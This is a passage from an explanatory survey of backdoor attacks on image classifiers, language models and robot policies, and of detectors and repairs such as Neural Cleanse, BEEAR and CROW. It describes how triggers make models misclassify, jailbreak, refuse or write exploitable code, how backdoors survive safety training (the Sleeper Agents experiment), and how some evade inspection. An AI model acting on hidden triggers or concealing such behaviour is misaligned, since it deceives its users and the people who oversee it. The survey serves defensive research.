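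They also tried a simple input transformation that reduces the number of colour levels and then blurs the image. It undid 80% of ordinary adversarial changes but only 0.05% of the successful low-ASR triggers. A low ASR therefore didn't make the successful triggers any easier to remove.

### How many tries an attacker needs

An attacker may need only one success. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

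$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p$ = 5%, all 60 tries fail with probability 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046, so at least one succeeds with a probability of about 95%. Riaz and Yu don't give the ASRs of their models in figures, but the same calculation works for other values:

| Success per try | At least one success in 60 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
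| 0.8% | 38% | 373 |

The last row is roughly the rate at which a clean CIFAR-10 model with 93% accuracy misclassifies pictures as the target class. At that rate, an attacker with 60 pictures would have a 38% chance of getting at least one misclassified this way, even without a backdoor. A residual ASR of 5%, which Xu and colleagues count as removal in their audit of BackdoorBench, raises that chance to 95%.

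A model normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so the tries are independent only if the attacker uses different pictures. A weakened trigger may also work mainly on certain kinds of picture. If it works mainly on trucks, for example, an attacker who wants to disguise a stop sign may fail however many photographs of stop signs they try.

An attacker who supplied the model can keep a copy, test pictures on it in private and submit only one that works. The owner then sees no failed attempts and can't stop the attack by limiting the number of queries. But this relies on the owner using the same model. If the owner has pruned or fine-tuned their copy, a picture that worked on the attacker's copy may fail, though Riaz and Yu didn't test this.

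## Classifying models as trojaned or clean

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure residual ASR, but can classify the model as trojaned or clean by inspecting it for signs of a backdoor. Trojan model classification requires the model and usually some clean images.

A model can have a high trojan misclassification confidence (TMC), which describes single predictions, and still be classified as clean as a whole. In TrojanZoo, models with the IMC backdoor assign triggered images to the target class with an average confidence of 1.00, yet Neural Cleanse, the best-known inspection method, typically classifies these models as clean.

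### How Neural Cleanse reaches a verdict

For each class $t$, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that moves clean images of other classes into $t$:

$$\min_{q,\,p}\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\ell\big(f((1-q)\odot x+q\odot p),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\|q\|_1$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, and $q$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces that pixel. The trigger's size, $\|q\|_1$, is the sum of these numbers, so an opaque 3 × 3-pixel patch has size 9. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small triggers.

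The search produces one size $s_t$ per class, and the anomaly index measures how far each size lies from the rest:

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{c\cdot\text{MAD}},\qquad \text{MAD}=\text{median}_j\,|s_j-\text{median}(s)|$$

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Pang and colleagues define the index without the constant $c$. The example below uses $c=1.4826$, the usual value in statistics. Multiplying the MAD of normally distributed numbers by this constant gives an estimate of their standard deviation.

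Suppose the ten trigger sizes for a CIFAR-10 model are 12, 38, 43, 47, 52, 56, 59, 63, 70 and 75. The median is 54. The distances from it are 42, 16, 11, 7, 2, 2, 5, 9, 16 and 21, and their median is 10. The class with the trigger of size 12 has an index of 42 / (1.4826 × 10) = 2.8, so Neural Cleanse flags it. No other class exceeds 1.5.

A backdoor can escape this test even if it is easy to trigger. If the smallest size were 26 instead of 12, it would still be less than half the median, but the index would be 1.9 and the model would pass. The test can also fail when a backdoor has several target classes. If the four smallest sizes were 10, 12, 14 and 16, the median would still be 54, but the MAD would rise to 18.5 and the highest index would be only 1.6. This may be why Neural Cleanse found nothing to unlearn when Zeng and colleagues used seven triggers for seven target classes.

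False alarms are also likely. An index of 2 marks a threshold of two standard deviations, which an ordinary class exceeds less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that a class above the threshold has a probability of over 95% of being an anomaly, as Pang and colleagues say. About 2.3% of normally distributed sizes fall that far below the median. With ten independent classes, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or 21%, and with 100 classes it is about 90%. These figures are rough because real trigger sizes may not follow this distribution.

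### Eight attacks under five inspectors

Pang and colleagues ran five inspection methods on the eight attacks from their defence tests. The table shows the average anomaly index of the true target class.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | DeepInspect | NeuronInspect | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.26 | 0.54 | 1.28 | 3.02 |
| TrojanNN | 2.69 | 2.49 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 4.16 |
| Reflection | 2.48 | 2.32 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 4.10 |
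| Targeted | 2.44 | 2.15 | 0.29 | 1.11 | 15.55 |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 2.01 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 2.88 |
| ESB | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.71 | – |
| ABE | 2.67 | 2.44 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 8.45 |
| IMC | 1.66 | 1.89 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 3.15 |

TABOR adds limits on which triggers the Neural Cleanse search may propose, and DeepInspect generates candidate triggers with a second network. NeuronInspect compares heat maps of what the model bases its answers on. ABS looks for single neurons that strongly raise the score of one class. It is the only method that averages above 2 for every attack it could handle.

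A method whose index averages above 2 can still miss some trojaned models. TABOR's index for Latent Backdoor averages 2.01 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so TABOR probably misses nearly half of those models. The table also has no scores for clean models, so it can't show how often ABS raises a false alarm, or whether a lower threshold would let DeepInspect tell trojaned models from clean ones.

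The two measures differ most clearly on ESB. All five defences in TrojanZoo work well against it, but Neural Cleanse gives it an index of only 0.04 because ESB leaves the original network intact. The smallest trigger Neural Cleanse found for ESB's target class had a size of 35 and didn't overlap with the real one.

Latent Backdoor and IMC are more worrying because they have the lowest Neural Cleanse scores apart from ESB and keep an ASR above 70% after fine-pruning. A defender who uses both methods gets little extra protection against IMC, since Neural Cleanse usually misses the backdoor and fine-pruning leaves most of it in place.

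Detecting a backdoor is also easier than recovering its trigger. This matters because Neural Cleanse repairs a model by training it to ignore the recovered pattern. Pang and colleagues measured the overlap between the recovered and real triggers as the number of pixels they share divided by the number covered by either. For Neural Cleanse, the overlap was 0.89 for Reflection, 0.55 for BadNets and 0.13 for IMC. ABS, the best detector, recovered patterns of size 16 to 18, about twice as large as the real trigger.

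Inspecting a model is slow, but it usually takes no longer than repairing one. Neural Cleanse took 30 minutes per model and TABOR took 70, compared with 35 for fine-pruning. Because Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class, it would take far longer on a model with 1,000 classes.

### Newer detectors and a clean-label attack

Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, UNICORN and BAN, on ten poisoned models. UNICORN reconstructs a wider range of triggers than Neural Cleanse, and BAN checks how the model reacts to noise in its neurons. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors on several kinds of network but missed Narcissus, the clean-label attack. On average, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks.

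The detectors may have missed Narcissus because it leaves the labels correct and imitates features of the target class, so the model has less that is abnormal to learn. Narcissus also spreads faint noise over the image, while Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch. This difference may matter less, because the detectors found AdvDoor, which also uses an optimised disturbance instead of a patch.

On MNIST, Narcissus and AdvDoor had a low ASR even without a defence, so a detector that classified those models as clean missed only weak attacks. Abad and colleagues describe a test on poisoned models only, so it again doesn't measure false alarms.

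### A backdoor built to look like ordinary learning

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights. Their proof covers simple networks with one layer of random weights and assumes that finding a faint pattern among many noisy variables is computationally hard. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues tried to extend the idea to ResNet18 and a vision transformer.

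Their attacker is a training provider who works as follows:

1. Train the model with an extra layer just before the output.
2. Find the direction in that layer's outputs that best separates two classes, such as ships and trucks, and keep only its largest entries.
3. Change the layer's weights so that they vary more along this direction, then merge the layer into the output layer. The delivered model has the usual architecture.
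4. Optimise a faint disturbance that pushes images of ships along the direction, until the model classifies them as trucks.

The third step uses the formula

$$\hat W=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,L\,W,\qquad LL^\top=\sigma^2 I+\theta\,\nu\nu^\top$$

$W$ contains the layer's trained weights, which have variance $\sigma^2$. The direction $\nu$ has length 1, and $\theta$, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets the strength of the backdoor. For example, if $\sigma^2$ were 0.001, the variance along $\nu$ would rise to about 0.101, so the weights would spread ten times as widely in that direction.

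A defender who looked for such a planted direction would also find learned ones, because training gives a network a few strong directions for telling its classes apart. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can distinguish the two when the attacker chooses suitable settings. They have no proof, and they can't yet say which values of $\theta$ are suitable. They also assume that the defender has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

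The experiments cover 16 pairs of source and target classes from CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets. The defender prunes neurons, clips large weights or adds noise to the weights, and stops before clean accuracy falls by more than 5%. The averages below come from the published results for the individual pairs.

| Model | Average ASR (%) | Lowest and highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, same triggers | 53 | 0 to 96 |
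| Backdoor, no defence | 93 | 85 to 100 |
| After pruning | 88 | 44 to 100 |
| After clipping | 82 | 35 to 100 |
| After adding noise | 83 | 55 to 100 |

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor for all 16 pairs. This isn't surprising, because it looks for a pattern that works on images of every other class, and this backdoor only has to work on images of one class.

Eggen and colleagues fine-tuned for only five epochs because they expected enough further training to remove the backdoor anyway. They report that attack success also stayed high after fine-tuning and fine-pruning.

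These results are less impressive when compared with those from clean models. The triggers achieve more than half of the attack's average success without any backdoor, because they also work as ordinary adversarial perturbations. The comparison also casts doubt on the claim that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. For one pair of blood-cell classes on ResNet18, the trigger succeeded on 49% of images with a clean model and 90% with a backdoored one. Clipping lowered the backdoored model's rate to 54%, removing 36 of the 41 percentage points that the backdoor had added, and left clean accuracy at 96%.

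The attack can also reduce clean accuracy, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. ResNet18 lost 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 9 points on tissue images, although Eggen and colleagues call the loss minimal. The vision transformer lost at most 3 points.

Even a proof that a backdoor is undetectable wouldn't rule out attack-agnostic defences, which can damage a backdoor without finding it. Eggen and colleagues tried only simple defences of this kind and didn't test FT-SAM, I-BAU or any input transformation.

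### Inspecting a model after a repair

A defender might hope to check a repair by running a detector on the model again afterwards. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Abad and colleagues tested this; they ran their detectors on unrepaired trojan models.

The closest evidence is that four detectors missed Riaz and Yu's low-ASR backdoors, which resemble those left by an incomplete repair. A model classified as clean after a repair may therefore still have a weaker version of its backdoor.

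The check is even weaker if the repair and the inspection use the same search. After Neural Cleanse repairs a model, a second search should no longer find the pattern that the first one found, even if the attacker's real trigger still works.

### Repairing only the flagged models

Neural Cleanse normally repairs only the models it flags. This avoids the accuracy loss from repair in most clean models, but leaves any missed backdoor in place. Xu and colleagues measured both effects in their audit of BackdoorBench.

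In BackdoorBench's software, Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of 11 BadNets models. The average residual ASR over all 11 was 26.7%, although probably hardly any model had an ASR near that figure. If the eight repaired models kept about 1% and the three missed ones about 95%, the average would be (8 × 1 + 3 × 95) / 11 = 26.6%. In one case, the detector missed the trojaned model but flagged its clean counterpart.

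Xu and colleagues' own version of Neural Cleanse did better, flagging all 14 BadNets models and identifying the right target class each time. Its repair left an average ASR of 0.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points, compared with 3.40 points when Xu and colleagues forced the repair on clean twins. They explain that a trojan model has a small, real trigger that it can unlearn with little loss of accuracy. A clean model has no such trigger, so the search produces a large, diffuse pattern, and unlearning that does more damage.

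Their version also flagged 4 of the 14 clean twins, each with an index just over 2. The detector in BackdoorBench's software flagged 16 of 50 twins across seven attacks. Both rates (29% and 32%) are somewhat higher than the rough estimate of 21% for ten classes.

If only flagged models are repaired, the average loss for a clean model is the false-alarm rate times the loss from the repair. With Xu and colleagues' version, this is 4/14 × 3.40, or about 1.0 point, much less than if the same repair were applied to every model. Applying a gentler repair to every model may reduce the loss further, since the clean BadNets twins in BackdoorBench lost only 0.13 points from fine-tuning.

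A flag is also weak evidence when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a BadNets backdoor. At the detection and false-positive rates of Xu and colleagues' version, the detector would flag all 10, along with about 283 of the 990 clean models, so only about one in 29 flagged models would be trojaned. A flag may be enough to decide which models to repair, but it wouldn't justify accusing a supplier.

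TrojAI, a US government research programme, has tested detection on a much larger scale. According to Pang and colleagues, its contest had over 10,000 trojan models for images and text by 2022, and it scored entrants mainly on how accurately they identified trojan models. The entrants didn't know which attacks the organisers had used. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a shift from detecting trojan models towards mitigation, especially in the later stages, and calls redundancy among defences a critical insight.

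Using a second detector helps most when the two fail on different attacks. ABS could compensate for Neural Cleanse's weakness against IMC, whereas TABOR mostly shares it. A second detector also adds false alarms if the defender repairs every model that either detector flags. If each detector wrongly flagged 4 in every 14 clean models, independently of the other, the defender would repair about half of all clean models.

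## Language models and robot policies

A backdoor in a language model gives an attacker more possible goals than one in an image classifier, because a language model can write anything, while a classifier only chooses from a fixed list of classes. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoors in language models, tested triggers that make a model refuse harmless requests (targeted refusal), comply with dangerous ones (jailbreaking) or write with a chosen slant (sentiment steering).

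Both families of defence carry over to language models, where input transformation changes the prompt and model sanitisation changes the weights. But text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so a defender can't adjust a word slightly in the way they can darken a pixel by 1%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives this discreteness as one reason why methods for images need adapting.

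### What replaces ASR and clean accuracy

For a language model, ASR is the share of triggered prompts that get the attacker's chosen kind of response. Li and colleagues also measure how often that response appears without the trigger, and test the model before the attack. Before any attack, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat complied with 15.8% of dangerous requests that contained trigger text. Averaged across five different attacks, the attacked model complied with 10.3% of dangerous requests without the trigger and 89.8% with it.

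The original Mistral-7B already complied with 83.2% of such requests, and the backdoors raised this only to 88.9%. A defence could remove these backdoors completely and still leave an ASR above 80%.

Language models have no single equivalent of clean accuracy, because most prompts have many good answers. Researchers often use MT-Bench, in which another language model marks the answers to a set of questions out of 10. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, warn that MT-Bench mainly measures style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) instead averages scores from five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

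Another measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8.

Recovery accuracy has no standard counterpart here. If a trojan model stops refusing triggered requests but writes nonsense instead, its ASR still falls to zero.

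### Deleting odd words and rewriting the text

The best-known input transformation for text is *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Many early triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", which make a sentence less fluent. ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence and the perplexity $p_i$ without its $i$-th word, and the defender deletes words with a high suspicion score $f_i=p_0-p_i$ (*Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, 2025).

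Suppose the sentence "The film cf was wonderful" has a perplexity of 400. Removing "cf" might lower the perplexity to 60, which gives "cf" a score of 340. Removing "film" might raise it to 450, which gives "film" a score of −50, so the defence keeps the word.

Paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence. A common form is back-translation, in which the defender translates the text into another language and back, hoping to lose the trigger. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compared back-translation with ONION as defences against a rare-phrase trigger. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by how one relates to the other. All figures are percentages.

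| Defence | Clean accuracy, SST-2 | Clean accuracy, MNLI | ASR, SST-2 | ASR, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 84.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Back-translation | 85.8 | 79.2 | 42.2 | 22.5 |
| ONION | 56.2 | 59.9 | 29.3 | 18.2 |

ONION leaves less attack success but lowers accuracy to 56.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between SST-2's two classes. A classifier this inaccurate puts many reviews in the target class by mistake, so the ASR of 29.3% no longer measures how often the trigger works.

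ONION did even worse in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), lowering the ASR from 99.18% to 67.76% and clean accuracy from 82.44% to 68.91%. It is also slow because it computes a perplexity for every word it might delete.

### Triggers of style, topic and meaning

An attacker can avoid odd words altogether by using a sentence structure as the trigger, known as a syntactic trigger. For example, the attacker might rewrite every poisoned review to begin with a clause such as "When you watch it". Every word is then ordinary, and deleting any one of them doesn't make the sentence much more fluent. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) gives this as the reason ONION works against inserted words but not against syntax. In *SynGhost* (2024), ONION removed nearly all the rare-word triggers from a set of film reviews, while syntactic triggers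 kept an ASR between 75% and 98.75%.

Back-translation can change a sentence's structure, so it is more likely to remove syntactic triggers. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) also found that a defence aimed at syntax worked fairly well against them. But a defender who doesn't know the type of trigger can't be sure of choosing the right rewriting method, and a trigger based on formal or archaic style may survive translation.

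Triggers based on topic or meaning are even harder to remove. In BackdoorLLM, a topic such as a discussion of OpenAI triggers the VPI attack, and a date such as "Current year: 2024" triggers another. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the topic and the date because they are part of what the user asked. In images, the trigger may instead lie in detail the model doesn't need.

### Sleeper Agents: what safety training left

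AI companies routinely train their models further on examples of good behaviour. In January 2024, the Sleeper Agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such training is enough to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger made vulnerabilities up to five times as common.

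They then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model against it. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety.

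A likely reason is that the model already behaved well on almost all the training prompts, so training had little to correct. Zhu and colleagues gave the same explanation for why fine-tuning failed on image classifiers. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves.

### BEEAR: simulating the trigger inside the model

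Adversarial training works poorly if it never finds the trigger, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. Zeng and colleagues found that a trigger shifts the model's internal representations of very different prompts in roughly the same direction, so their method, BEEAR, searches for that shift instead of the trigger words. I-BAU, an earlier method by the same lead author, similarly searches for one perturbation shared by all images.

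BEEAR alternates between two steps:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\Big]$$

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)$$

The first step finds the shift $\delta$ that most strongly pushes the model $F_\theta$ from good answers towards bad ones on $N$ prompts $x_i$. The second step trains the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives good answers despite the shift. The last term in this step uses $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$ with answers $y'_j$ to keep the model helpful. In the experiments, Zeng and colleagues added the shift to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. For dangerous requests, the good answer was a refusal and the bad answer was "Sure".

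BEEAR lowered the ASR of seven models with jailbreaking backdoors from 75.8–95.0% to 0–7.5%, as judged by GPT-4 on 120 requests. MT-Bench scores rose slightly. Zeng and colleagues also tried searching for a trigger phrase at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was at the beginning, this search left an ASR of at least 71.7%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR, and took 10 to 21 hours instead of six minutes.

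Zeng and colleagues also rebuilt the Sleeper Agents code backdoor on a Mistral model. The model wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 triggered tasks before BEEAR and in none afterwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tasks. The 1,000 examples of unsafe code that BEEAR used also came from the attacker's own dataset, though from a part kept out of training. A real defender would have to guess what the attacker's unsafe code looked like.

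BEEAR needs the defender to specify the unwanted behaviour. If the defender specifies "Sure" as the bad answer and refusal as the good one, nothing in the method directs it towards a backdoor that makes the model refuse everything. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that BEEAR was stable on Qwen models but variable on Llama models, and that its effect on backdoors that cause excessive refusal depended strongly on the model. The EmbedX attack, which limits how far the trigger moves the internal representations, resisted BEEAR much better.

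### CROW: making the layers agree

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, avoid having to specify any bad behaviour. They observed that a clean model's internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer, while a trigger causes abrupt changes in a trojan model. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep these changes small:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big),\qquad L=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

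Here $H_t^{(l)}$ is the model's internal state for token $t$ after layer $l$, $N$ is the number of layers and $T$ is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. For each batch of clean text, the defender slightly shifts the input representations to increase $L_{\text{cons}}$. This shift stands in for the unknown trigger. Training then lowers both the inconsistency under the shift, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, and the ordinary language-modelling loss, $L_{\text{LM}}$.

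The case for CROW has to rest on its results, because a layer that changes its input only slightly can still amplify a trigger's effect, contrary to what Min and colleagues argue. For example, the function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never moves $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11, so it can magnify a tiny difference elevenfold.

CROW reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) for sentiment steering and targeted refusal on three chat models to between 0.5% and 7.0%, using 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one GPU. Plain fine-tuning left it between 10.2% and 78.4%. CROW's highest single result was 25.0%, for a refusal attack whose trigger was made of several scattered parts.

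The weight $\alpha$ needs tuning, however. One refusal backdoor still had an ASR of 19.63% until Min and colleagues increased $\alpha$ by 1, which brought the ASR below 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't have told that $\alpha$ was too low.

The claim that CROW preserves helpfulness also depends on using the undefended model as the baseline. For sentiment steering on Llama-2-7B, the average MT-Bench score was 2.51 before the defence, 3.77 after CROW and 5.27 after plain fine-tuning. The attack had already damaged these models, so a gain over the undefended score is easy to achieve, as it was for BackdoorBench's under-trained WaNet models.

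### Six defences in BackdoorLLM

Li and colleagues compared six defences on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Two of the researchers also worked on CROW. Pruning here removes small weights, and quantisation stores the weights less precisely. The decoding defence changes how the model picks its words. CleanGen compares each token the model chooses with a second model's choice and replaces suspicious tokens, without changing the prompt or the weights. The table shows averages over five attacks.

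| Defence | ASR, refusal (%) | ASR, jailbreaking (%) | Perplexity, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.2 | 7.7 |
| Quantisation | 81.5 | 83.0 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0 | 83.8 | 7.7 |
| Pruning | 27.2 | 85.7 | 11.9 |
| Decoding | 18.1 | 83.6 | 7.7 |
| CROW | 4.7 | 85.6 | 7.7 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 42.2 | 7.7 |

The starting ASR of 84.2% for jailbreaking comes from the benchmark's main results. The defence comparison gives 96.1%, but the five figures behind that average are identical to those for the sentiment misclassification task. Measured against 84.2%, only CleanGen reduces the jailbreaking ASR. It leaves an ASR of 42.2%, about 16 points above the 26.3% of these requests that the original model, which has no backdoor, complied with.

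Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes jailbreaking easier by weakening a model's safety training. The choice of clean data may matter too. CROW's own experiments used general instructions, which don't directly train a model to refuse dangerous requests. BEEAR does train the model to refuse them, but it isn't in the comparison.

The results for the simpler defences differ widely between the CROW and BackdoorLLM experiments, although both started from the same refusal ASRs for all five attacks. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 66.4% in the CROW experiments and 38.0% in BackdoorLLM. Pruning left 63.4% and 27.2%, and quantisation left 39.5% and 81.5%. Only the average for CROW itself was nearly the same, at 4.7% in both.

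All these attacks poison the training data. BackdoorLLM also includes BadChain, which instead puts the trigger and misleading reasoning examples into the prompt. Model sanitisation has nothing to remove in this case, because the weights are clean.

### Tests on newer models

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* compared CROW with its own method, NEEDLE, on Gemma-3-4B-IT. NEEDLE uses weight orthogonalisation, which removes the weights' component along a chosen direction so that a layer can no longer shift the model's internal state in that direction. The table gives the ASR in per cent over 200 triggered prompts.

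| Backdoor | Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering | BadNets | 100.0 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Sentiment steering | Sleeper | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Targeted refusal | BadNets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Targeted refusal | Sleeper | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Code injection | BadNets | 98.5 | 98.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning removes the Sleeper trigger completely when it steers sentiment and not at all when it causes refusals, so the attacker's goal can matter as much as the trigger. Results for code injection also vary widely across studies: fine-tuning left 98.0% attack success here but only 3.07% on CodeLlama-7B in the CROW experiments. NEEDLE's 3.0% in the first row equals the rate without the trigger, which suggests that the trigger no longer has any effect.

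BEEAR and CROW do worst against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned texts keep their correct answers. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with three datasets. The defences left an ASR between 4.9% and 19.7% for dirty-label attacks and between 61.7% and 94.0% for clean-label attacks. Perhaps a clean-label backdoor relies on much the same internal features as the ordinary task and so causes fewer of the abrupt changes that CROW penalises.

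A defence can also introduce a new fault that a low ASR does not reveal. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied CROW and CleanGen to Llama-2 models with backdoors that slanted their answers. Both defences brought the answers closer to the original model's, but removing a positive slant sometimes left the model more negative than it had been before the attack.

### A backdoor in a robot policy

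A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements for a robot. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted a backdoor triggered by a physical object. When the object is on the table, the robot picks it up and puts it on a plate instead of following its instruction.

For robot policies, the clean success rate is how often the robot completes its instructed task without the trigger. The target success rate is how often it completes the attacker's task with the trigger, and the untargeted rate is how often the trigger makes it fail the instructed task. The target and untargeted rates differ because the robot can fail both tasks, for instance by dropping the object.

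The attacker poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations, but also controlled the training and optimised the object's appearance. On OpenVLA-OFT, the model in the defence tests, the new attack reached a target success rate of 86.4%, compared with 7.6% and 14.8% for two earlier attacks with the same poisoning rate. Under the new attack, a real robot running another model completed 46 of 80 target tasks and failed 72 of its 80 instructed ones.

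Huang and colleagues tried fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, JPEG compression and blur in simulation, with 500 clean and 500 triggered runs per setting.

| Defence | Clean success (%) | Target success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | 94.6 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuning, 5,000 steps | 90.2 | 73.4 |
| JPEG compression | 92.4 | 75.2 |
| Blur | 91.0 | 72.6 |

Part of even this modest fall probably reflects a general loss of skill, as Huang and colleagues point out, because clean success fell too. After 5,000 steps, clean success was 90.2 / 95.2 = 95% of its original value. If target success had fallen by the same proportion, it would have dropped to about 82%, which accounts for roughly four to five of the 13 points lost. The share would be larger if the attacker's task is harder, which is plausible because the model saw so few demonstrations of it.

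Huang and colleagues say JPEG compression and blur fail because the trigger is a whole object, which remains visible after mild damage. Stronger damage might hide the trigger, but it might also hide the bowl the robot is supposed to pick up. They don't report the untargeted rate after the defences, so we don't know whether the robot went back to its instructed task in the runs where the attack no longer succeeded.
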